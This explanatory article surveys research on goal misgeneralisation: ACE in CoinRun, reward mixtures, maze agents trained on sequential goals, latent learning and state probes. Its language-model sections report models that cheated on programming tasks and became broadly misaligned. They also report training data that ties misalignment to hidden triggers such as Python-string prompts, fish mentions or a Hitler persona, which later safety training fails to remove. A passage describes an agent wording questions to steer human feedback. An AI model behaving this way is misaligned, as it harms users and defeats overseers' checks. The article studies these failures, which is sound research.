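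The labels alone don't show which candidates are worth generating. In the interview, Armstrong describes pictures of one handwritten digit above another, labelled "zero" if both digits are zeros and "one" if both are ones. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But any curve or stroke in either digit would also separate the labelled pictures, so there are hundreds of possible rules.

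Pictures narrow the choice even without labels, because they show which features vary separately. If many of them show a zero above a one, or the reverse, those features are the top and bottom digits. If they instead combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, different features matter.

Armstrong and colleagues cite an earlier method that builds on the same idea. It trains one network with several outputs and penalises their mutual information, or how much one output reveals about another, on unlabelled data. Suppose one output in the rube factory classifies by colour and another by shape. If half the unlabelled objects are red cubes and half are blue eggs, the outputs always agree, and their mutual information is one bit. If red cubes, red eggs, blue cubes and blue eggs are equally common, neither output helps predict the other, and their mutual information is zero.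 The penalty therefore favours this pair of outputs only if the unlabelled data includes red eggs or blue cubes.

### The ACE agent in CoinRun

ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) applies this approach to the CoinRun levels in which the coin has moved. Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, two of the paper's five authors, worked at Aligned AI, the company developing ACE. The algorithm is proprietary, and the paper describes its inputs and outputs but not how it forms its hypotheses.

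The agent first trained on ordinary levels, with the coin at the right-hand end, and collected examples of rewarded and unrewarded situations. Each example contained the two latest images of the game, which together show how the character is moving, and a bar whose shade of grey encoded the agent's action.

It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places. It moved mostly right, received no rewards, and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each level. ACE compared these images with the labelled examples and produced two candidate rewards, R₀ for reaching the right-hand end and R₁ for getting the coin.

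The researchers proposed two ways to continue. In the first, a person sees two images, each showing a situation that one of the candidate rewards scores highly, and picks the one that should earn a reward. This single bit of feedback selects R₁. The agent then trains for another 100,000 time steps on levels with moved coins, using its own estimate of R₁ as the reward. In the second, a "prudent" agent gets no feedback and maximises the average of R₀ and R₁.

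The table gives results for 50,000 new levels. The baseline is a program that randomly alternates between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent with one bit of feedback | 71.70% | 16.20 |

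Armstrong and colleagues describe ACE's result as a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent, since its gain over the baseline is about 4.5 times as large (16.20 versus 3.63). This ratio depends heavily on the baseline. A baseline program that ran to the right and dodged monsters better would pick up more coins by accident, which would shrink both gains and change their ratio. The two agents differ by 12.57 percentage points.

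The agents' movements are better evidence that ACE changed the goal. In one short level, both agents jumped over the coin and reached the right-hand wall. The ACE agent then jumped back for the coin, while the standard agent kept jumping against the wall. In another level, with monsters near the coin, the standard agent stayed at the left, but the ACE agent went straight to the coin and won before the monsters could reach it.

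Unlike the standard agent, ACE explored levels with moved coins, trained on them, and had a person answer its question. The prudent agent beat the standard agent by 6.29 points without that answer, so the answer doesn't account for the whole improvement.

The ACE agent also failed to get the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. It may have died on the way or run past the coin, and the success rate does not distinguish the two. Abdel Sadek and colleagues addressed this problem in their mazes by also scoring each trained agent on the proxy goal. A mouse that missed the cheese but still reached the corner had kept its skills. A similar score for ACE would show how many of its failures were still goal misgeneralisation. Comparing ACE with an agent that received real rewards on moved-coin levels would also show how many of the coins a well-trained agent can reach.

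No independent test of ACE seems to have been published. Later work on the same failure took other approaches. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) studies CoinRun agents that can ask for help during a level, and *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses feedback from a language model.

### When to ask

An agent with several candidate rewards doesn't need to ask which is right unless they conflict in practice. Armstrong proposes a measure of how much they conflict. Let f(r) be the weight of candidate r, which is higher if r is simple and fits the labels well. Let m(r) be the most reward the agent could expect if it maximised r. The measure is:

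Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r)

The first term is what the agent could get if it pursued each candidate separately. The second is the most it can get from the weighted mixture with a single policy. Suppose R₀ and R₁ each have a weight of one half. In a level where the agent can both reach the end and get the coin, both terms are 1 and the measure is 0. If it can do only one, the second term falls to 0.5, so the measure is 0.5. When the measure is above some threshold, the agent should ask for feedback or become more cautious.

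In CoinRun, asking was easy because two pictures made the difference obvious. Asking may be much harder when the candidates involve abstract concepts in an advanced system's model that no picture can show. It also takes up people's time. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* measures how an agent's performance changes with the share of time steps in which it asks for help. It doesn't include a penalty for asking in the agent's reward, because the burden of asking differs so much between applications.

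A more capable agent might also be able to predict how the wording of a question will affect people's answers. If one wording would lead people to choose R₀ and another R₁, the agent effectively chooses its own reward by choosing the wording. Armstrong suggests training it on examples of manipulative and honest questions, but accepts that a capable enough agent could also predict the labels on those examples, and so steer them. In the AXRP interview, he describes asking a human as a practical stopgap for current systems.

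### Maximising a mixture

The agent can instead pursue all the candidates at once. Armstrong's standard example is an AI that learns from videos of happy people. Its training fits both the goal of making people happy (R₁) and the goal of making videos of happy people (R₂). Suppose the AI has ten units of resources, and each unit can either make one person happy or produce 100 videos. The table compares the average of the two rewards with the conservative mixture log(R₁) + log(R₂), using natural logarithms.

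| Units spent on people | Happy people (R₁) | Videos (R₂) | Average | log(R₁) + log(R₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | −∞ |
| 1 | 1 | 900 | 450.5 | 6.80 |
| 5 | 5 | 500 | 252.5 | 7.82 |
| 9 | 9 | 100 | 54.5 | 6.80 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 | −∞ |

The average is highest when the AI puts all its resources into videos, only because each video takes so little to make. The logarithmic mixture is highest when the AI splits its resources equally. Equal proportional gains count equally in this mixture, so going from one happy person to two counts as much as going from 100 videos to 200. The mixture also falls without limit as either reward approaches zero, so the AI never abandons either goal completely. If each video took a tenth of the resources, every finite entry in the last column would rise by the same constant and the best split would not change.

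The prudent CoinRun agent used a plain average, which is less risky there. Each reward is at most 1, so the agent can't make up for ignoring the coin by reaching the end of the level many times.

The logarithmic mixture protects against committing entirely to the wrong goal, but it wastes half the resources on videos. The waste grows with the number of candidate goals. If ten candidates each need their own resources in the same way, the goal people want gets only a tenth.

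It also fails when candidates directly oppose each other. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong, raised the case of someone who has always wanted a high bank balance. This preference could extend to always wanting a high balance, or to wanting a low one once the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that keeps growing, reaches a certain length. Both fit everything the person has done so far. Suppose the balance b can be anything from 0 to 10, and the candidates beyond that length are R₁ = b and R₂ = 10 − b. Their average is 5 whatever the balance, so the agent has no preference between balances. The logarithmic mixture is highest at a balance of 5, so the agent would give up half the money to accommodate the absurd second candidate.

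Armstrong replied that the mixture is "more a placeholder than a full method" and that it does not really work for strictly opposed values. He would exclude the strange candidate because it is more complicated and because other human preferences don't suddenly reverse for no reason. People would also say, if asked, that they don't want their values to behave like that. Filan asked how a programmer would put this into code, and Armstrong compared the difficulty to the problem of induction, which is how to justify any prediction from past experience. As with the definition of splintering, the method depends on a prior judgement about which extensions are natural.

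Armstrong thinks choosing among candidate rewards is the smaller part of the problem. If an AI is unsure whether its reward refers to happy people or to videos of happy people, he said, most of the work is already done. Neither asking a human nor mixing the candidates can help if the intended reward is not among them.

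## Maze agents given a second goal after the first

Developers often train an agent on one goal and later on another, using a second reward that covers only the new goal. If the old goal object never appears in the second round of training, an agent that no longer pursues it gets the same reward as one that still would, and the two behave differently only when the object appears again.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) gave agents a second goal after the first. They used small mazes, where they could repeat the experiment with many pairs of goals, and worked out a formula that predicts much of what the agents did.

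### Coloured shapes in a maze

Each maze is an 8-by-8 grid with randomly placed walls. The agent receives a picture of the maze and can move up, down, left or right. Reaching the goal object gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Each step that doesn't reach it gives a reward of -0.1, so the agent does best by taking the shortest route. The episode also ends if the agent hasn't reached the goal after 200 steps.

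Each goal is a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring, which gives 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on a second goal, with one copy for each red or black object. They left out blue second goals because red and blue each take up one channel of the image, so the results should mirror each other. The main analysis covers 108 agents, of which 12 are one-stage and 96 are two-stage. Another 190 agents trained in mazes that also held an unrewarded object, for a total of 298.

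Each test maze contained two objects. Brown and Young added a colour (green) and two shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond) that had never been goals, so there were 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. The researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two objects it had never seen together, so its choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young checked by giving each object a score *s* for each agent, and assuming that the agent picks object A over object B with probability

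1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

This strongly constrains the choices. If an agent picks a cross over a ring 73% of the time and the ring over a plus 73% of the time, the cross scores 1 higher than the ring, and the ring scores 1 higher than the plus. The cross therefore scores 2 higher than the plus, so the agent should pick the cross over the plus 88% of the time.

The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent reached more often in the rest. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of these held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences in mazes unlike any they had trained in. But an agent drawn to the most conspicuous object would also be consistent, so finding the source of the preferences requires comparing agents with different training.

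### What the second goal left in place

For that comparison, Brown and Young averaged each agent's scores over all objects that share a feature, such as all the red ones.

Some features influenced the agents' preferences more than others. An agent trained on a red cross later preferred crosses to red objects. An agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds, and preferred diamonds only weakly. Across the one-stage agents, the cross shape had the most influence and black had the least, perhaps because the maze walls are also black. Shape generally mattered more than colour, as earlier studies had found for convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network these agents use.

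Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although its second goal had neither feature. To confirm the pattern, Brown and Young compared agents whose training differed only in one feature of the first goal, such as whether it was blue. The feature scored much higher when it had been part of the first goal.

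Third, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to prefer red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. This is probably because an agent that already heads for red things will reach a red cross without learning anything about crosses. The training curves fit this explanation. Rewards often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but in some cases they did not drop, because the new goal had a feature the agent was already pursuing.

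Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

Because of this, the order of training can affect what agents value. When the two goals shared a feature, agents often valued crosses much less if the cross came second. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

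### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young predict these preferences with *latent policy gradients*, a method that replaces the agent's network of 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes. The numbers are latent because the researchers have to infer them from behaviour. The method simulates each training stage by adjusting the numbers to raise the reward, then uses the adjusted numbers to predict the agent's choices.

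It needs three ingredients:

- φ lists an object's features, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for each it lacks.
- *w* is the list of latent numbers, which changes during training.
- *S*, the saliency matrix, is a table of numbers that controls how quickly the agent comes to value each feature, and how much training on one feature affects the value of another.

The method multiplies *w* by *S* to get a value for each feature, then adds up the values of the features that an object has, so the object's value is *v* = φ·*Sw*. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability *p* = e^v / (1 + e^v).

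In each stage, the simulation adjusts *w* to increase

J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The first term is the chance of reaching the goal. The second, *h*, is the entropy of the outcome, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to succeed or fail. The weight on *h*, τ, represents how far the trained agent falls short of perfect. If τ were zero, the goal's value, *v*, would keep growing as long as training continued. When τ is positive, *v* stops growing at 1/τ. Brown and Young's fitted τ is 0.698, so *v* levels off at about 1.43, which corresponds to reaching a lone goal 81% of the time.

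Every adjustment moves *w* in the same direction, *Sᵀ*φ, where *Sᵀ* is *S* with its rows and columns swapped. This makes it possible to calculate where a stage ends without simulating the steps. If *w*₀ is the list before the stage, then the list after it is

w = w₀ + ((1/τ − φ·Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²) Sᵀφ

The numerator, 1/τ − φ·*Sw*₀, is the amount by which the new goal's current value falls short of 1/τ. The denominator, ‖*Sᵀ*φ‖², is the sum of the squares of the entries in *Sᵀ*φ. The formula is approximate because the simulation takes only 100 steps in each stage. It applies only when the goal is the only object in the training mazes.

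The lists that give the goal a value of exactly 1/τ form a hyperplane in ten-dimensional space, and training moves *w* to the nearest point on it. A second stage moves *w* from there to the nearest point on another hyperplane. This is the smallest change that meets the new goal, so much of the first stage's effect on *w* can remain.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from Brown and Young's data. There are three features, in the order red, cross, diamond. Let *S* be the identity matrix, so that all features are equally easy to learn and none affects another. Let 1/τ = 2 and *w* start at (0, 0, 0).

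The first goal is a red cross, so φ = (1, 1, 0). Its value is 0, which is 2 short of the target, and the sum of squares is 2. The formula therefore adds 2/2 = 1 to both red and cross, giving *w* = (1, 1, 0).

The second goal is a red diamond, so φ = (1, 0, 1). Its value is already 1 because it is red. That is 1 short of the target, so the formula adds 1/2 to the weights for red and diamond, giving *w* = (1.5, 1, 0.5). Training on the red diamond alone would have given *w* = (1, 0, 1).

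| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond | Value of red cross | Value of red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Red diamond only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

After the second stage, cross still has a value of 1, red has risen to 1.5, and diamond has only half the value it would have had without the first stage. The old goal, the red cross, is therefore worth more than the new one, the red diamond. In a maze with both objects, the agent reaches the red cross first in 59% of episodes, the red diamond in 36%, and neither in 5%. When it reaches one of them, it chooses the old goal about 62% of the time. Yet in the second-stage mazes, which contain only the red diamond, it does as well as an agent trained on the diamond alone.

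If the goals share no features, the second stage leaves the first goal's value at 2 and raises the second's to 2. The agent then has no preference between them, whichever it trained on first.

If the second-stage mazes also contain the old goal object without a reward, each step lowers the value of the old object's features as well, by an amount that depends on how often the agent would still choose it.

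In the real agents, features were not equally easy to learn. In Brown and Young's fitted matrix, cross has a strength of 8.9, red 4.5, diamond 3.5 and black 1.6. Training from zero on a red cross would put about two thirds of the goal's value on cross and one third on red. For a red diamond, 56% would go to red and 44% to diamond. This agrees with the first finding, in which one agent favoured crosses and the other favoured red objects. The matrix also includes effects between features. For example, training on a diamond raises the value of circles, and training on a cross lowers the value of rings.

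### How well the formula works

The full method uses the same 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents. The table compares it with simpler versions. The error measures how far the predicted frequencies are from the observed ones, and would be 0 for a perfect prediction. For the last column, the researchers fitted each version only to one-stage agents and tested it on two-stage agents.

| Version | Error on all agents | Error on two-stage agents after fitting to one-stage agents |
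|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| No effects between features | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Gives all three outcomes equal chances | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The version that uses only the last stage does clearly worse than the full method, which is good evidence that the first goal still matters after the second stage. The evidence that order matters is much weaker. Ignoring order barely increases the error on all agents, and when Brown and Young tested the versions with and without order on training histories left out of the fitting, the two differed by less than the standard error.

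The choice of goals may be part of the reason. Of the 96 two-stage agents in the main analysis, 48 had goals with nothing in common and eight had the same goal twice, so only the other 40 could show a strong effect of order. Ignoring order worsens the results more in the last column, which covers only the two-stage agents. Brown and Young conclude that the effect is real but explains little of the overall variation, and that their method may not fully capture it.

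Even the full method has noticeable error. Any method that scores an object by adding up the values of its features would have an error of at least 0.125 on these agents, so some of their preferences must depend on combinations of features. In settings other than these mazes, goals may not divide into features at all.

The experiments also used one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages. Each agent trained from a single random seed, so chance could explain any one agent's preferences, such as those of the agent that kept heading for blue objects and diamonds. The averages over many agents are more reliable. Brown and Young add that much longer training might weaken the influence of earlier goals.

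### Language models that pass the usual tests

Developers also train language models in stages, often relying on a later stage to correct problems from an earlier one. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether later training removes a bad behaviour or only makes it harder to find.

They started from *emergent misalignment*. In earlier work, Betley and others had trained GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code. The model then gave harmful advice and endorsed extreme views on subjects unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the questions were worded to resemble programming tasks.

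Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and trained them further on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and collected 100 answers to each, which another model judged. They asked the questions both in the ordinary way and with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's message) telling the model to format its answers as Python strings, as in the insecure code examples.

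After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. It also did about as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The original GPT-4o gave none.

The rate is very low. The three training runs produced about 2,400 answers per condition, and 0.41% of these is about ten. This result would be fragile on its own, but the researchers found the same pattern in GPT-4.1, in the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1, and with a different set of benign conversations. Other reminders of programming, including a note that the user was a Python programmer, also triggered the behaviour.

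Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training on insecure code changes how the model behaves in general and also ties bad behaviour to particular contexts, such as code templates. Later training on ordinary conversations corrects the general change but may not remove the tie to those contexts, since a model that misbehaves only when asked for a Python string can already answer ordinary questions well. The experiments did not test this hypothesis directly.

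### Similarities to the mazes, and differences

In both studies, something from an earlier stage persisted through a later one, but performance in the later stage did not reveal it. Cues from the earlier stage were also scarce or absent in both cases. The second-stage mazes did not contain the first goal, and ordinary conversations contain few cues from the insecure code.

But the maze agents showed their old, often strong preferences as soon as a suitable object appeared, while the language models misbehaved only in a particular context, and rarely even then. Brown and Young did not test whether an agent would pursue its old goal only in certain kinds of maze, which would have been a closer match. The second stage also differed in purpose, since it gave the maze agents a new goal, whereas the benign conversations were meant to remove the bad behaviour.

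The maze agents and the language models also differed in what they retained. An agent trained on a blue diamond kept its preference for blue objects and diamonds, whereas language models trained on insecure code later gave bad answers about other subjects. Brown and Young's ten numbers have no obvious counterpart for the language models' behavior, and nobody seems to have tried their formula on a language model.

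Finally, the language models learned by imitating example answers, without reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and others that did use reinforcement learning. In that work, models learned to cheat on programming tasks and became misaligned more broadly. Later safety training removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. That is much more than 0.41%, and it appeared in ordinary agent tasks without a specially designed prompt.

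### Mixing, excuses and other remedies

Developers could instead dilute the bad examples with good ones in a single stage. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with recipes. The fish recipes contained poisonous ingredients, such as oleander leaves, and the others were safe. When 10% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave more when the same questions mentioned fish or the sea, as in "hey I feel bored on a fishing boat". At higher proportions, misaligned answers appeared even without mention of the sea, especially in GPT-4.1.

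Another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model has an innocent reason for it. Developers leave out the instruction when people use the model. In one experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Models trained on this data without inoculation said their name was Hitler 31% of the time when a question had the same format as those 90 examples. Models trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never said this without a system prompt, but did nearly every time when the researchers restored the instruction. For some of these models, even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" triggered the behaviour.

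A developer who doesn't know what was wrong with the training data is unlikely to guess such triggers. Training a model on its own answers instead of another model's sometimes helps. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to write insecure code for users who said they needed it for teaching. On questions with a similar classroom framing, 8.0% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned when another model had written the training code, and none were when GPT-4.1 had written it. But in an experiment where models learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions, the same change made almost no difference to Qwen3-32B (15.1% against 16.1%).

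Small details of the data can also change the apparent result. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first suggested that a few good examples were enough to undo emergent misalignment, but most of this effect depended on differences in answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push models into misalignment and back again repeatedly. Claims that later training has permanently removed a behaviour, or that it cannot do so, therefore both call for caution.

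If bad behaviour has become tied to a context, developers can add good examples in that context, much as moving the coin in a few training levels helped in CoinRun. *ContextLift* (2026) reproduces the finding of Dubiński and colleagues, then tests this remedy by attaching contexts to safety examples. When the contexts came from everyday chats, misalignment rates on three datasets were still 6.0%, 15.3% and 22.3%. Using contexts from the fine-tuning data instead removed more than half of the remaining misalignment. This requires access to that data, but developers don't have to know which part of it is harmful.

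## Information present in training that the reward never required

In 1929 the psychologist Hugh Blodgett reported that rats could learn their way around a maze before they had any reward for doing so. Rats that found no food at the end kept making wrong turns and seemed to learn very little, but once food appeared, their errors fell sharply within days. Edward Tolman, who extended this work, called the effect *latent learning*. EBSCO's *Cognitive maps* describes a typical Tolman experiment, in which three groups of hungry rats ran a maze once a day for twelve days. The first group always found food at the end, the second never did, and the third found it only late in the experiment. After that, the third group soon ran the maze about as well as the first.

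Other experiments tested whether animals also learn facts they have no immediate use for. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze containing food and water, and ignored both. When the rats were later put back hungry or thirsty, they went straight to what they needed. In a 1946 version by Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt, half the rats were hungry in the test and half were thirsty, and nothing during the exploration had indicated which a rat would be.

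Thirst is analogous to a refined target here. The rats had come across the water earlier but had never been rewarded for finding it. Similarly, an artificial agent can pass an object thousands of times in training without ever having to go to it, and its developers may later want it to do so.

### Codebooks, reversed facts and objects passed on the way

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) tested whether neural networks can do what the rats did. They call a task latent if the training experience contains everything needed to solve it but the model has never practised it. They also tested whether the model had each piece of knowledge and skill that the latent task needs.

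One test uses 4,096 invented codebooks. Each turns 40 input symbols into output symbols, so codebook 12 might turn A into 7 and B into 3. Researchers trained a language model from scratch on three kinds of document: the full list of pairs in a codebook, messages encoded with that codebook, and encoded messages accompanied by the list. For some codebooks, they left certain symbols out of every message. If B was one of these, 65 of the 129 documents about codebook 12 still included the pair that turns B into 3, but none of the messages used B.

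After training, the model could recite the whole list, including B. It could encode messages containing B if the list was in its context, and it could encode new messages from memory if they used the practised symbols. But it scored close to zero when a message consisted entirely of unpractised symbols like B and the list was not in its context.

The second test builds on the reversal curse, an earlier finding that language models trained on "X is Y's son" often can't say who Y's child is. Lampinen and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 invented facts, such as "dax are fiercer than fep", and on the reversed versions of 19,800 of them, such as "fep are meeker than dax". An eighth of the training examples stated a fact in both directions. They then tested the model on the 200 reversals it had not seen. The table shows the expected pattern with a more familiar fact.

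| Question | "Plato taught Aristotle" is in the context | The fact appeared only in training |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Correct | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Correct | Usually wrong |

The model scored close to zero on the unseen reversals, which fitted this pattern. It had learned the facts and could reverse a fact given in its context, but it could not reverse facts it had to remember.

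The third test is closest to the rat experiments. An agent moved through mazes of small rooms and saw only the 5-by-5 area around it. Each maze held 20 objects. In training, the agent had to find 15 of them, and it often passed the other five on the way. These five held-out objects differed from maze to maze, so the agent practised finding every kind of object somewhere. Lampinen and colleagues trained some agents by reinforcement learning on images and others by imitating the best routes, written out as text. Both kinds of agent reached the held-out objects much less often than the practised ones. Their scores on the held-out objects were still well above zero, because an agent that wanders will sometimes find an object by luck.

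None of these models could ignore what the task didn't need, because the language models had to predict every part of their training documents and the reinforcement learning agents had to reconstruct what they saw. Training therefore required the models to predict the held-out objects, but never to find a route to them.

### Learning what the current task asks for

Lampinen and colleagues explain the failures in terms of an experience *x*, a task *t*, and the correct response *f(x, t)*. Training on this combination adjusts the network's parameters to make *f(x, t)* more likely, and the model can often give that response later without *x* in its context. The model may be able to work out the response to a different task *t′*, *f(x, t′)*, when *x* is in its context, but training on *t* does not directly train the parameters to store that answer. For codebook 12, *t* is reciting the list and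 *t′* is encoding a B. In the maze, *t* is going to the blue pyramid and *t′* is going to the red sphere beside the path.

There are some exceptions. In earlier work, models were trained on separate statements that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When addressed as Latent's AI, they sometimes answered in German. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a chain of associations could produce this behavior, and note that success rates in such studies are usually low.

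A similar effect appeared in a fourth test, which used a made-up hierarchy of categories. If a model has learned that other birds have wings, it can guess that eagles have wings without combining any facts about eagles. When such associations were strong, a model did fairly well even on reversals it had never seen. It did worse when the wrong answers came from the same branch of the hierarchy as the right one, so that the model could no longer find the answer by association.

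The theory therefore predicts failure only when the later task differs enough from the practised one. Lampinen and colleagues have no independent measure of that difference, so it is hard to predict whether a particular new target will cause failure. Their tests do show that a model can have all the parts of an answer and still fail to combine them.

### Retrieving old episodes

The models did well when the relevant facts were in context, so one remedy is to put old experiences back into their context. Animals may do something similar with *episodic memory*, the memory of particular events. Damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in such memories, impaired latent learning in some rat experiments but not in others.

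Lampinen and colleagues gave their models three to seven old documents or episodes along with each task, in both training and testing. At least one was relevant, and in most of the tests the others were random distractors. With this help, the language models did very well on the latent codebook and reversal tests. Retrieving only irrelevant documents did not help with reversals. Training on much larger batches without retrieval did not help either, even though those models learned from much more text.

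The researchers selected the relevant documents themselves, which they call oracle retrieval. A real system would have to find the right episode among everything it had stored, perhaps with no obvious clue that it was relevant, and people often fail at this too.

Retrieval also helped in the mazes, but agents still reached the held-out objects much less often than the practised ones. For the text-based agents, the researchers retrieved only earlier routes through the same maze that included the object, and found that these also had to start at or near the agent's current position. This was particularly generous help, since such a route is close to a set of directions. The image-based agents were handicapped because they received memories saved by an earlier version of the network, before further training changed it.

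A model also has to learn how to use what it retrieves. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the documents that stated a fact in both directions, the model with retrieval scored only about 12% on the latent reversals. In a similar experiment with codebooks, the model with retrieval scored about 6%. Both models had worked with retrieved documents throughout training, but that alone had taught them little about how to use them. Maze agents also failed on held-out objects if each training episode contained only one goal, which gave them no reason to reuse what they had seen earlier in the episode.

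### Practice without a reward

*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models improve without rewards and then gain more from rewarded training, much as the rats did. This seems at first to contradict the failures above.

Researchers had Qwen and Llama models write several answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. This kind of training usually makes an answer more or less likely depending on how it compares with the model's other answers to the same problem. In the first, unrewarded stage, nobody checked the answers, and all of them got the same positive weight. Training therefore made the model more likely to repeat whatever it had written, while a penalty kept it close to its starting point. The models then went through rewarded training on the same kind of problem.

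The table gives the best average score, in per cent, that three of the models reached on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Unrewarded stage only | Rewarded training only | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

Some gains from the unrewarded stage are large. The Llama model in the table went from 23.0% to 64.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It received no information about which answers were right, so it could probably already solve many of these problems, and the training made it do so more consistently.

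The evidence that unrewarded practice improves later rewarded training is much weaker. The extra stage added between 0.4 and 3.1 points across all six models tested on mathematics. The largest gain, for Qwen2.5 1.5B, comes mostly from two benchmarks with only 30 and 40 problems. Solving five more of those problems accounts for 2.5 of the 3.1 points.

Xiong and colleagues also prove that the unrewarded stage cannot lower expected performance if the model writing the answers already favours better tokens more strongly than the model it started from. The proof depends heavily on that assumption, which may not hold in practice. One of the models they trained to operate computer screens got slightly worse at finding the right place to click, falling from 78.4% to 77.3%.

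The two studies tested different things, so they don't conflict. The language models practised mathematics without a reward and were later rewarded for it, like Blodgett's rats, which ran the same maze before and after the food appeared. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a model can use its experience for a task it has not practised, as the rats did when they became thirsty. To test that with unrewarded practice, researchers would have to change the task along with the reward.

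### Hidden states and the best possible return

In the codebook and maze tests, the missing skill would have earned no reward in training. But an agent can also fail to learn something that would have raised its reward. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) studies this with small machines whose workings the experimenter knows completely.

A *finite automaton* has a fixed set of states and a rule that determines its next state from its current state and the symbol it receives. The parity automaton has two states, which record whether it has received an even or an odd number of 1s. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged.

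In each episode, an automaton receives a sequence of symbols (4 to 32 in training). At each step, the agent has a 50% chance of choosing the symbol, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether it is in control and how many steps remain. It doesn't see the automaton's state, but it could always work it out from the symbols. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the automaton finishes in an accepting state, which for parity means an even number of 1s, and 0 otherwise.

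Because the rules are known, Allchin can calculate the best possible return. Let V(q, r) be the chance of success from state q with r steps left, p the chance that the agent is in control, and δ(q, a) the state that follows when symbol a arrives in state q. Then V(q, 0) is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the others, and

V(q, r) = p × (highest V(δ(q, a), r − 1) over all a) + (1 − p) × (average V(δ(q, a), r − 1) over all a)

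Suppose one step remains in the parity task. With probability one half, the agent controls the last symbol and can guarantee success. Otherwise the symbol is random and the agent succeeds half the time. The best achievable return is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, so no earlier action changes it. An agent that plays at random succeeds half the time, which is 0.5/0.75, or 67%, of the best return. To do better, it must choose correctly at the last step, which requires knowing whether the number of 1s among as many as 31 earlier symbols is even.

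Allchin then checks whether the agent's network has kept track of the state. A *probe* is a simple classifier that tries to predict the state from the network's internal activity. The measure of success is recovery:

recovery = (probe accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

The baseline always guesses the most common state. If it is right 50% of the time and the probe is right 70% of the time, recovery is 0.4. Allchin also trained the same kind of network directly to report the state, and it did so perfectly. So when a probe fails on a trained agent, the network had the capacity to represent the state but did not learn it.

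With a weak training algorithm, parity agents earned 66% of the best return, no better than random play, and the probe did little better than guessing. Training for five times as long changed neither result. A stronger algorithm, PPO, raised the return to about 80% of the best. The probe also improved, but stayed well below the level reached with direct training on the state.

### Automata that never forget

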